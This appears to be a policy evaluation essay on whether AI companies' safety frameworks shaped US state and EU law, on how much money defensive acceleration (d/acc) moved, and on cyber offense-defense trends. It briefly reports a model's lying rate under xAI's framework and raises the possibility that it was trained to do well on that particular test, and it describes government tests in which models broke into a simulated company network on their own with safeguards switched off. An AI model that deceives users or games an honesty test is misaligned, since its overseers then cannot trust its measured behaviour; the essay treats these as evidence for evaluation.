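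Companies have good reason to promise what they already planned to do, because such a promise requires nothing new of them and pleases the government. In the White House study, all 16 companies satisfied only one of the indicators that required them to report something, the one on what their models can do. Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards such reporting, and a company would be unlikely to keep its product's abilities secret anyway.

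The study wasn't designed to separate what companies were already doing from what they started doing after they signed. Part of its search used an AI tool to look for relevant actions a company had taken since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. Some of the actions that earned points may therefore have come before the promise. Testing whether the promises changed what companies did would also require scores from before each company signed, and from similar companies that never did. A reviewer with access to budgets and approval emails could check whether managers had planned a measure before they promised it.

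Defenders of public commitments can accept all this and still think the promises matter. A company may promise only what it already plans to do, but plans change when money runs short or a rival pulls ahead. Once the promise is public, dropping the plan is easier to notice and does the company more harm. On this view, the effect of a commitment appears years later, when a company keeps doing something it would otherwise have stopped.

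There is good evidence that promises make it easier to see when companies back away from them. Stelling and colleagues could compare Google DeepMind's two versions line by line only because the company had published both. When the four leading developers weakened their pause promises, news outlets reported it, including Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic published a long explanation, evidently because it felt it owed people one.

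The evidence that backing away from promises hurts companies is weaker. All four companies did so, and Anthropic still came first in the institute's index five months later. Legal pressure may increase the harm. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children. Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a federal consumer-protection inquiry could turn companies' voluntary safety statements into evidence against them. But if companies face greater penalties for breaking promises, they can also protect themselves by promising less. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards.

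However, xAI also added its 50 per cent limit on lying in that revision, and the limit may have had some effect. After the coding model that broke the limit, the company released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent. Engineers may have made the model more honest because of the limit, they may have trained it to do better on that particular test, or the result may be a coincidence. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have only the score.

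## From company policies to law

Supporters of responsible scaling claim it has had a larger effect outside the companies. Karnofsky wanted company policies to be a testbed for regulation. Three American states have since passed laws on safety frameworks, and the European Union has a code of practice that calls for such frameworks. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks "served as a foundation" for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

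If AI laws came from companies' responsible scaling policies, responsible scaling now affects companies whose managers never wanted a framework. But a law can resemble a company's policy without coming from it, because both may draw on older safety rules or the same advisers.

### What each law requires

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed its law on 29 September 2025. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer is large if it has used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights and how it handles risks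 from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have almost the same core requirements. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework and give it to EU officials. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, notes that Californian frameworks are less detailed but must be public.

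| Rule | What it requires about frameworks | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish one and follow it | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, described "in detail" | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, with yearly audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
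| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories write one, follow it and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Traces of company policies in California

The order of events is consistent with the claim. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, companies made their promises in Seoul in May 2024, and California's legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025. One of the law's findings is that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Anthropic wrote to legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and others already followed, and gave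 its RSP as an example.

These statements are weaker evidence than they look, because the people who made them wanted the bill to pass. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so Wiener had good reason to present the new one as requiring what companies already did. The organisations sponsoring the bill made the same argument in a letter reproduced in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), calling the bill's demands on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They would probably have said this whatever the source of the bill's text.

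Legislative staff had less reason to promote the bill, and they listed different sources, none of them company policies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report of an expert group that Newsom set up after his veto. Much of the bill's text fits this account. Like SB 53, SB 1047 had a threshold of 10^26 calculations, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Until the last round of amendments, SB 53 also used SB 1047's term, "safety and security protocol", for what it now calls a framework.

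SB 53 may also look like a company policy simply because the governor and the industry disliked parts of SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to write safety protocols, submit to audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Without the parts they disliked, roughly all that remains is a duty to write and publish a safety plan.

That duty could also have come from older safety regulation. Since 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency has required plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans. Newsom's expert group argued for disclosure partly by pointing to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about lung cancer. So a legislator who had never heard of responsible scaling might still have proposed published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

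The requirement that developers describe their capability thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them is hard to attribute to SB 1047 or chemical regulation. Anthropic and METR made that idea central to responsible scaling in 2023. The Seoul commitments also called for thresholds and could be the direct source. Even so, they probably helped spread responsible scaling rather than being a separate cause, since Anthropic's policy came first and many companies copied it.

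SB 1047 most likely provided the bill's structure and much of the political pressure, while company frameworks provided the content of its main requirement. The frameworks probably also made the bill easier to pass, since opponents could hardly call a requirement impossible when several companies already met it. Drafting notes showing that Wiener's staff worked from a company's policy would be much stronger evidence of the frameworks' influence than anything public.

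Responsible scaling also deserves only part of the credit. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, supported the bill, as did trade unions and children's groups.

### One template in three states

The three state laws are not independent, so they shouldn't be counted as three separate successes. New York's legislators passed their own version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's bill became law, and it already required a safety framework. But Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

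The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the entire original text. It repeats California's definitions and its finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. The similarity is close to proof that New York copied California, but it adds very little evidence that California copied the companies.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as modelled in significant part on California's and New York's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the "same core regulatory template" in all three. Newsom called California's law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An evaluator should therefore count the three laws as one adoption that spread, with some extra credit for New York's first version.

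A company can also influence a law by lobbying, whether or not it has a safety framework. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, lists Anthropic among those whose concerns legislators addressed in late amendments. The changes clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. This is evidence that Anthropic influenced the bill, but little evidence that its safety framework did.

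In Europe, the case that company frameworks influenced regulation is much stronger for the code of practice than for the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act before any company had a framework, but independent experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025, when several were available. The code's safety chapter asks signatories to define levels of risk by what a model can do and to plan stronger safeguards for each higher level. This is closer to responsible scaling than anything in the American laws. But the companies took part in the drafting, so here too it is hard to separate the influence of their written policies from that of their lobbying.

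### Having a policy and having safeguards

A law can require a company to have a safety policy without requiring any particular safeguard. Suppose one developer promises in its framework not to release a model until its filters block 99 per cent of a set of test attacks, then releases one whose filters block 97 per cent. California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own rule. If a competitor promises only "appropriate" filters and releases a model whose filters block 60 per cent, it has probably complied, even though its model is much easier to misuse.

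The state laws therefore give companies another reason to write vague frameworks. California prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't claim safeguards it lacks, but it can still choose weak ones and describe them accurately.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of $10 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $300 million. Under SB 1047, a first offence that caused harm could have cost the developer up to 10 per cent of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run.

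Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that much of the most promising regulation requires companies to have something like an RSP. He conceded that lawmakers had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions. He thinks that in the current political climate it is much easier to require practices companies already follow than ones no company has adopted.

The EU code is a partial exception, because signatories agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. They set their own test for what is acceptable, but EU officials can challenge it. Karnofsky also understates how close California came to banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which included that ban, but Newsom vetoed it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had an "unreasonable risk" standard, but the final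 version does not. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticised the standard for giving the attorney general too much discretion.

### A floor or a ceiling

This history supports critics who think that company-written standards limit the law to weak requirements. Once lawmakers treat current practice as the measure of what is reasonable, anything stricter looks extreme. Legislators in both states had voted for stricter rules than the companies were offering, but both governors eventually signed laws closer to what the companies already did.

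Legislators weakened even SB 53 before it passed. To meet opponents' concerns, they removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a duty to publish risk assessments of models used only inside the company. Companies instead send summaries of those assessments to the state confidentially. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. So Anthropic, whose own policy had helped provide the model for the bill, was also arguing against going much beyond that model.

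Defenders reply that the alternative was no law. This argument is strong in California, where the governor had already vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, which had little to do with company frameworks. But he wrote in his veto message that "Safety protocols must be adopted", so he might have accepted some law on the subject even if no company had published a framework.

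The reply is weaker in New York. Hochul didn't veto the RAISE Act, and when she negotiated over it, she could ask for California's text. Without that text, she might have settled for something between the two versions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Opponents had other ways of weakening the bill, though. Its sponsors say in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that technology lobbyists and investors spent millions fighting it.

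Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary practices would serve as a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best available if it wasn't. Illinois's law is some evidence that they can serve as a floor. Illinois enacted an audit requirement ten months after California's legislators removed one from SB 53. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the other two laws have no equivalent. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the auditors must be free of financial conflicts, and that companies must publish a summary of the findings with a redacted report.

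So legal requirements can become at least a little stricter. But Anthropic and G42 had already promised outside reviews of their compliance, so Illinois may require no more than the most willing companies had already offered. Its auditors will also be checking frameworks that the companies wrote themselves.

### What companies have done under the laws

By December 2026 only California's law and the EU's rules were in force, and most of the visible changes in conduct were new documents. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (19 December 2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the California law. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than making its RSP the legally binding document, and said that the RSP would remain voluntary.

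In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the law ensured that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it openly dropped its promise to pause. That promise was in the policy Anthropic had kept voluntary, and nothing suggests that SB 53 made it harder to drop. A company can put its more ambitious commitments in a separate voluntary document, and the law will mostly protect the ones in the document it writes for regulators.

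The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra is an early test of SB 53. Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, so an outside group that finds a breach has to persuade that office to act.

The law's largest effect may be on companies that had no framework, or would have let theirs lapse. Detecting this effect would require comparing those companies' spending on safeguards, or their delayed launches, before and after January 2026.

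California's Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of the safety incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027, and New York's new AI office must do the same from 2028. Both states will combine the incident reports and remove the companies' names. Unlike with the chemical industry's emissions reports, no one will be able to use the summaries to compare companies with strong frameworks to those with weak ones.

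## Defensive acceleration: citations, programmes and money

No legislature has written defensive acceleration (d/acc) into law, and companies don't publish d/acc policies that outsiders could assess. Buterin asked people to build and fund different things, so evidence of his influence must come from what they wrote, which programmes they started and where they sent their money. The name has spread since November 2023, mostly among people who work on Ethereum or invest in start-ups. Money that went to defensive technology because of d/acc is much harder to find.

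### Who took up the name

In the week the essay came out, the cryptocurrency news site Unchained praised it but wrote that it was easy to see d/acc as "a rebranding of the left-wing libertarianism" already common in the Ethereum community. If so, many of Buterin's first supporters already agreed with him, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that he changed anyone's mind.

The d/acc day at Devcon, held in Bangkok on 14 November 2024 according to Devcon's schedule, raises the same doubt. Buterin was one of its four organisers. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* lists speakers from Community Notes and the prediction market Polymarket, both older than d/acc. In Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), Buterin appeared with the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. The organisers hoped to inspire "actionable outcomes and potential projects", and an evaluator could check whether they did by looking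 for a project that began there.

Some people have adopted the name d/acc without its focus on defence. Buterin complained in his January 2025 review, *d/acc*, that some who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE", and that many enthusiasts for decentralised AI pay too little attention to defence. Decentralised AI was nevertheless one of the themes of the day he had helped to organise.

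In 2025 he also broadened the d/acc label, which in 2023 was about protection, to include technology that helps people "thrive", such as pol.is, an online tool that helps groups reach better judgements. The broader label covers more existing projects, so a count of d/acc projects from 2026 isn't comparable with one from 2024.

### What a citation count would miss

A citation count, the number of documents that list a work among their references, shows that other writers mentioned the work but not how they used it. Some citations are made only to show familiarity with the subject, as when an author lists Buterin beside five other people. Others criticise the work. Counts of how often a phrase appears have a further problem here, because people write d/acc, def/acc, dacc, "defensive accelerationism" and "decentralized accelerationism" for roughly the same thing.

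Eleven searches of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, produced a small sample in early December 2026. They covered "d/acc", "def/acc", "defensive acceleration", Buterin's two essays and "differential technological development". The search matched full texts by meaning, so it could find the idea without the name but could miss papers that only list Buterin's essays in their references. Of the seven works in the sample that discuss the idea, only one came up using the name. That share is not an estimate for the whole literature, because the queries were designed to find such discussions.

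*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) has a section on defensive acceleration and is pessimistic about it. To prevent catastrophe this way, defensive technology would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, which is a demanding requirement. Terrorists might also get hold of advanced AI, and the threat of retaliation doesn't deter suicide attackers. But the paper also lists questions for other researchers, such as which fields most need defensive technology and how governments could speed it up without developing it themselves. This critical citation may help develop the idea more than a favourable mention in a list would, though each adds one to a citation count.

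Five works use the idea, or weigh it up, under other names:

- *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes "differential access", in which developers give people who defend computer systems an advantage in using powerful AI. The options range from promoting access to denying it by default.
- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends steering the balance between attack and defence toward safety, often by building AI specialised for defence.
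- *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) recommends societal resilience, which means helping communities cope with harms that regulation fails to prevent. It mentions a programme on this at the UK AI Security Institute.
- *Small models, big threats* (2026) discusses "defensive AI" but warns that using AI to make and release a biological weapon may be much easier than using it to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population.
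- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports using AI for resilience but warns that work on defence can speed up attack as well. A tool that finds flaws in software, for example, is useful to whoever runs it.

If these writers had got the idea from Buterin, some of them would probably have cited him where they discuss it. Instead, the passages on resilience in the *Singapore Consensus* and *Comprehensive AI governance* cite research groups led by Bernardi and Gandhi, and the *Singapore Consensus* takes its point about defensive AI from the *International AI Safety Report*. Two of the five therefore partly repeat the same sources, and none of the five is good evidence that d/acc spread.

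The seventh work, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), was published a year before d/acc, so d/acc can't have influenced it. It discusses differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 proposal to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. The paper gives the example of delaying advanced AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosafety. It warns that countries and companies may struggle to coordinate such a delay.

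Buterin acknowledges the resemblance, since "differential" is one of the words he uses to spell out the "d" in d/acc. His version mostly leaves out the delay, so people can follow it without first getting everyone else to agree. For an evaluator, the most useful sign of his influence is his condition that protective technology must not concentrate power, because a writer who wants defence to be decentralised as well as fast is more likely to have got the idea from Buterin than from Bostrom. *Asymmetry by Design* lacks this condition. Under differential access, somebody has to decide who counts as a defender and check their identity, whereas Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge.

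### A start-up programme that credits Buterin

The best-documented adoption outside Ethereum is Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme. Matt Clifford, who co-founded the firm, spent part of 2023 advising the British government on its AI Safety Institute and helping to lead negotiations for the Bletchley Park summit. When he came back, he asked himself what he could do about AI from the private sector. In *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024), he recommended the essays by Buterin and Nielsen, quoted Buterin's and said he would personally run a small group of founders in London in September 2024.

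Buterin very likely influenced Clifford's decision to back defensive companies as a group and to recruit founders using Buterin's term. Clifford adopted the term within six months of Buterin's essay, although he had no need to credit anybody. Given how he had spent the previous year, he would probably have done something about AI risk anyway.

It is less likely that d/acc increased Entrepreneur First's spending, since Clifford wrote that all of the firm's programmes had the same terms. Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas. If the firm then invested, it paid $125,000 for 8 per cent of the company and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. The def/acc founders also got Clifford as an adviser, access to speakers such as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and in a few cases permission to join with a company they had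 already started.

So the programme may have changed who got the money without changing the total. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask the founders what they would otherwise have built. Defence gained if a founder would otherwise have made a shopping app, but a founder who arrived and left with the same plan for a cybersecurity company might have found another investor.

The sums are small either way. If Clifford had funded ten companies, the investment would have come to $2.5 million. Lewin (2026) reported in *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise* that the firm had raised $200 million for its general business, which is 80 times as much.

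Microsoft, the group's exclusive cloud partner, offered start-ups in the group up to $350,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. The credits help companies that need to train AI models, but they aren't the same as cash. Microsoft also offers credits to start-ups outside the group, so some of the founders could probably have got them without a defensive theme.

### Buterin's own money

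Much larger sums have come from Buterin, but a lot of it came before d/acc. In 2021 he gave Crypto Relief, an Indian Covid charity, a large amount of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency whose creators had sent it to him unasked. Blockworks' *Buterin, Nailwal double down on funding Covid-19 research* put the gift's value at the time at $1 billion. In 2022 Crypto Relief allocated $100 million to Covid research projects that Buterin chose. In 2023 it gave another $90 million, and Unchained reported that Buterin added $10 million of his own.

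The aims were already much the same as those Buterin later gave d/acc. In The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*, he talks about ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light, and compares cleaning the air to cleaning the water, which stopped cholera. Crypto Relief wanted the projects to make as much of their research as possible freely available. In January 2025 Buterin listed open-source vaccines and growing interest in healthy indoor air among the ways d/acc was producing results, but he had been funding work in both areas before he named the philosophy.

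The largest reported figure comes from Kevin Owocki, co-founder of Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and other shared resources, mostly around Ethereum. In *d/acc Market Map*, Owocki (2026) wrote that Buterin's two funds, Balvi and Kanro, had distributed more than $400 million for open-source biosecurity, pandemic prevention and indoor air quality. He gave no yearly breakdown. If the total includes the money from 2022 and 2023, which seems likely, nearly half was committed before the essay.

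A breakdown by year would show whether Buterin's giving grew after November 2023. Even if it did, his long-standing concern about pandemics could explain both the essay and the grants. A framework is also supposed to get other people to act, and its author's own spending shows that he is sincere but not that he persuaded anyone.

In January 2026 Buterin pledged funds then worth about $43 million to projects including open and secure software and hardware, according to ForkLog. The pledge fits the computer security part of d/acc and came after the essay, so it is more plausibly an effect of the essay than the Covid grants are. But Buterin has spent his career on open-source software and cryptography, and might well have funded this work anyway.

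### A banner without an army

Owocki (2026) thinks d/acc is short of money. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, published in April, he called it "a banner without an army" and complained that nobody had mapped the field thoroughly, separated truly defensive projects from "acceleration wearing a defensive mask", or built a way to direct money to the best ones. He wanted evaluators to ask whether a product would work, whether it would help defenders if it did, and whether it could pay for itself. He also wanted funding to combine charity and investment, since an anti-deepfake company might earn billions while a shared technical standard might never earn anything.

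He proposed that a single organisation vet the projects, bring the funders together and become the centre of the field, adding that "Nobody else is positioned to do this." The description fits Gitcoin closely, and his market map already listed Gitcoin's identity and grant-making tools as examples of d/acc. Gitcoin also hoped to profit. In *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, Mathilda DV.eth (2026) proposed that Gitcoin get "upside" from projects it funded instead of only giving money away.

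Owocki could still be right that a technology with a single funder is fragile, and his own figures suggest that d/acc depends heavily on Buterin. But he didn't estimate how much money the field needs, or how much it already gets from people who don't use the name. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, lists grants for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness that include $427,900 to the University of Utah and $400,000 to Rutgers University. The Ethereum Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026) describes how the foundation and three partners began paying independent researchers in late 2024 to make Ethereum more secure, which is defensive work by almost any definition. Buterin is influential at the foundation and may have had some part in this, but the foundation would want a secure network even if he had never written about d/acc.

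Gitcoin's own enthusiasm was brief. Its plan for 2026 proposed concentrating on one field, "likely d/acc", with outsiders providing most of the money. The wider aims included showing that Gitcoin was "back". The later proposal called d/acc "the current meta" in Ethereum, gamers' slang for the strategy that is currently winning. One commenter calculated that the plan would put about $150,000 into matching donations, while Gitcoin would spend more than $1 million on its own operations.

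In *Gitcoin DAO*, the budget report for the first quarter, MathildaDV (2026) announced that the grants programme would relaunch as the d/acc Funding Initiative, and described a growing conviction that Gitcoin should focus on the threat AI poses to people's livelihoods. By June, Gitcoin (2026) was asking its community about "resilience" instead. The second-quarter report, also by MathildaDV (2026), doesn't mention d/acc. Gitcoin had budgeted $125,004 for experimental bets that quarter and spent $9,650, mainly on launching its own website. Most of the rest went to consultants building an app to steer people from the internet to local shops and gatherings. Gitcoin also keeps a separate pool for matching donations, so these figures don't cover everything it could have given, but Gitcoin (2026) described its funding request for the second half of the year as "a $1M bet" on the local platform.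 An evaluator who counted d/acc's adopters in March would have included Gitcoin, which had turned to other work by July.

### What a grant adds

Suppose a funder gives $10 million to a project developing an open-source vaccine. Without the grant, the project would have raised $6 million from other donors, who now keep their money. The grant's additionality is the $4 million that the project would not otherwise have had. If the funder took $3 million of the grant from its budget for air filters, defensive work as a whole gains only $1 million.

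The overall gain also depends on what the other donors do with the $6 million they saved. If they give $5 million of it to a different vaccine project, the gain rises from $1 million to $6 million. Grant announcements rarely include any of this information, so it usually has to come from the donors.

Something similar may have happened with Crypto Relief. Its founder started it to help India through a wave of Covid, so the $190 million it gave to Buterin's research projects might otherwise have paid for relief there. The research may have been a better use of the money, but the transfer may have added less than $190 million to the fight against disease.

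All of this measures what a grant added. To measure what d/acc added, an evaluator also has to ask whether the funder would have made the grant without d/acc. Suppose a funder gives $10 million to develop a vaccine. However useful the vaccine turns out to be, d/acc deserves no credit for it if the funder had already decided to pay for it, but does if the funder was about to give the money to a museum and changed their mind after reading Buterin.

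| Money | Amount | Date | What would probably have happened without d/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid research funds from Crypto Relief and Buterin | $200 million | 2022 and 2023 | The same, because the money came first |
| Entrepreneur First's def/acc investments | $250,000 per company | From September 2024 | Similar spending on a wider mix of companies |
| Microsoft's cloud credits | Up to $350,000 | Autumn 2024 | Credits for some of the same founders |
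| Buterin's pledge, including open and secure computing | About $43 million | January 2026 | Unclear, since he already favoured such work |
| Gitcoin's proposed d/acc campaigns | About $150,000 in matching funds | 2026 | Grants on another theme |

Entrepreneur First's programme is the item most plausibly caused by d/acc, but it is one of the smallest, and there is no case for attributing the largest item to d/acc.

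### Old work under a new name

Relabelling means giving existing work a new name, so that money appears to have moved when it hasn't. Owocki's market map includes the messaging app Signal, Polymarket and RISC-V (a free design standard for computer chips), all of which existed years before Buterin's essay. Including them is reasonable on a map of defensive technology, but counting the combined budgets of everything on the map as "d/acc funding" would credit Buterin with other people's work.

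A vaccine from the Indian company PopVax is a less clear case. MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026) reports that when the project reached a production milestone in March 2026, Buterin declared that the d/acc roadmap was "shipping". His fund Balvi had supported the project, and its founder had started with less than $50,000, so the support may have been decisive. That would be an achievement for Balvi, but whether it is also one for d/acc depends on when Balvi decided to fund the project and whether the essay influenced that decision.

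A new label can help existing work. A small team making air sensors may find investors more easily once it belongs to a recognised field, and any extra money would be an effect of the label. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the team's budget and plans before and after it adopted the name. If neither changed, the team only relabelled its work.

Owocki suggests giving every project on a map a two-sentence explanation of what attack it defends against and how. This would expose projects that use the d/acc name without the idea, such as an AI company that calls itself defensive because its software is decentralised. It wouldn't expose the relabelling of existing work, because a project like Signal could easily supply the explanation. A companion article, *d/acc Ecosystem* (Owocki, 2026), recommends rewarding projects for protection they have already provided. Results are easier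 to judge than plans, but this would send much of the money to work that people did without any encouragement from d/acc.

### The sum and the share

Even if all the money were additional, the total could be misleading. Suppose funders spend $1 billion on defensive technology in a year when companies spend $100 billion on general AI. The next year, funders spend $2 billion and companies spend $400 billion. Defensive spending has doubled, but its share of the combined spending has fallen from about 1 per cent to about half a per cent. Funders would have had to spend $4 billion to keep that share constant.

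The share matters to Buterin's argument because he wants protective technology to advance faster *relative to* technology that helps attackers. Owocki's $400 million equals about five hours of big technology companies' capital spending for 2026, which Gitcoin gives as $725 billion in its June post.

This comparison is fairer to some kinds of defence than to others. An air filter removes the same amount of virus however many data centres Microsoft builds, so for clean air the amount spent matters more than its share of the total. The share matters most where defenders compete with everyone else for engineers and chips, because a boom in general AI makes both more expensive. It also matters where attackers can use new models as soon as they are released, since each improvement gives defenders more to do.

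Some of the $725 billion also helps defenders. Microsoft's credits let defensive start-ups use data centres built for general AI, and the same model may help a criminal find a flaw in a bank's software and help the bank repair it. A better measure would be the share of computing power and skilled staff that goes to defence in each field, tracked from before November 2023.

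## Whether defence has gained on attack since 2023

In *d/acc*, Buterin asked for technologies that "shift the offense/defense balance toward defense". Spending figures show how hard people are trying to defend themselves, not whether that balance has shifted. Attack can improve faster than defence, so d/acc can fall short of this aim even if every defensive project succeeds.

Suppose attackers can mount 100 serious attacks a year on a country's hospitals, and the hospitals' security teams can stop 80 of them. Three years later, defensive programmes have given the teams better tools and they can stop 160, but attackers can now mount 300. Successful attacks have risen from 20 to 140 a year. The programmes all worked, since 220 attacks would have succeeded without them, but defence has still lost ground to attack because the share of attacks stopped has fallen from 80 to 53 per cent.

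An evaluator therefore has to ask separately whether defence gained on attack and whether d/acc left defenders better off than they would have been without it.

### The price of breaking into a network

One possible measure of the balance between attack and defence in computer security is how much an intrusion costs the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's staff had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier tests but not in Zero Energy, so the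 models had to find their own way through without human help.

| Model | Successes in completed attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra needed over 60 per cent less time and money than its predecessor. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

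*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) describes test conditions that limit what the December result shows. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would, though without any login details. They had no internet access. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this test required.

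The lack of a security team is the test's most important limitation for judging d/acc. All three models faced the same network, so the results show that attackers' tools improved, but not whether defenders' tools improved faster. A better test would give defenders the newest model and a fixed budget to strengthen the network, then have the same model attack it on an equal budget. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show which side was gaining. Because of the setup error, the result is also better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI plans to test the two separately.

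Other tests also show attack improving quickly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security evaluator Irregular, covers attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group.

AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. AISI's previous estimate, a doubling every eight months, implied less than a threefold increase. However, the series starts a year after Buterin's essay, and defenders can use many of the same skills.

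### The race to patch

Defenders can use AI models to find flaws before attackers do. To judge which side is ahead, an evaluator would compare the time between a flaw's discovery and most users installing a fix with the time an attacker needs to find and exploit the same flaw. Companies tend to publish counts of discovered flaws, which can't show this.

In February 2026, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, which are shared code that other programs use. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing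 and patching them. After confirming a flaw, Anthropic tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details (Anthropic, 2026).

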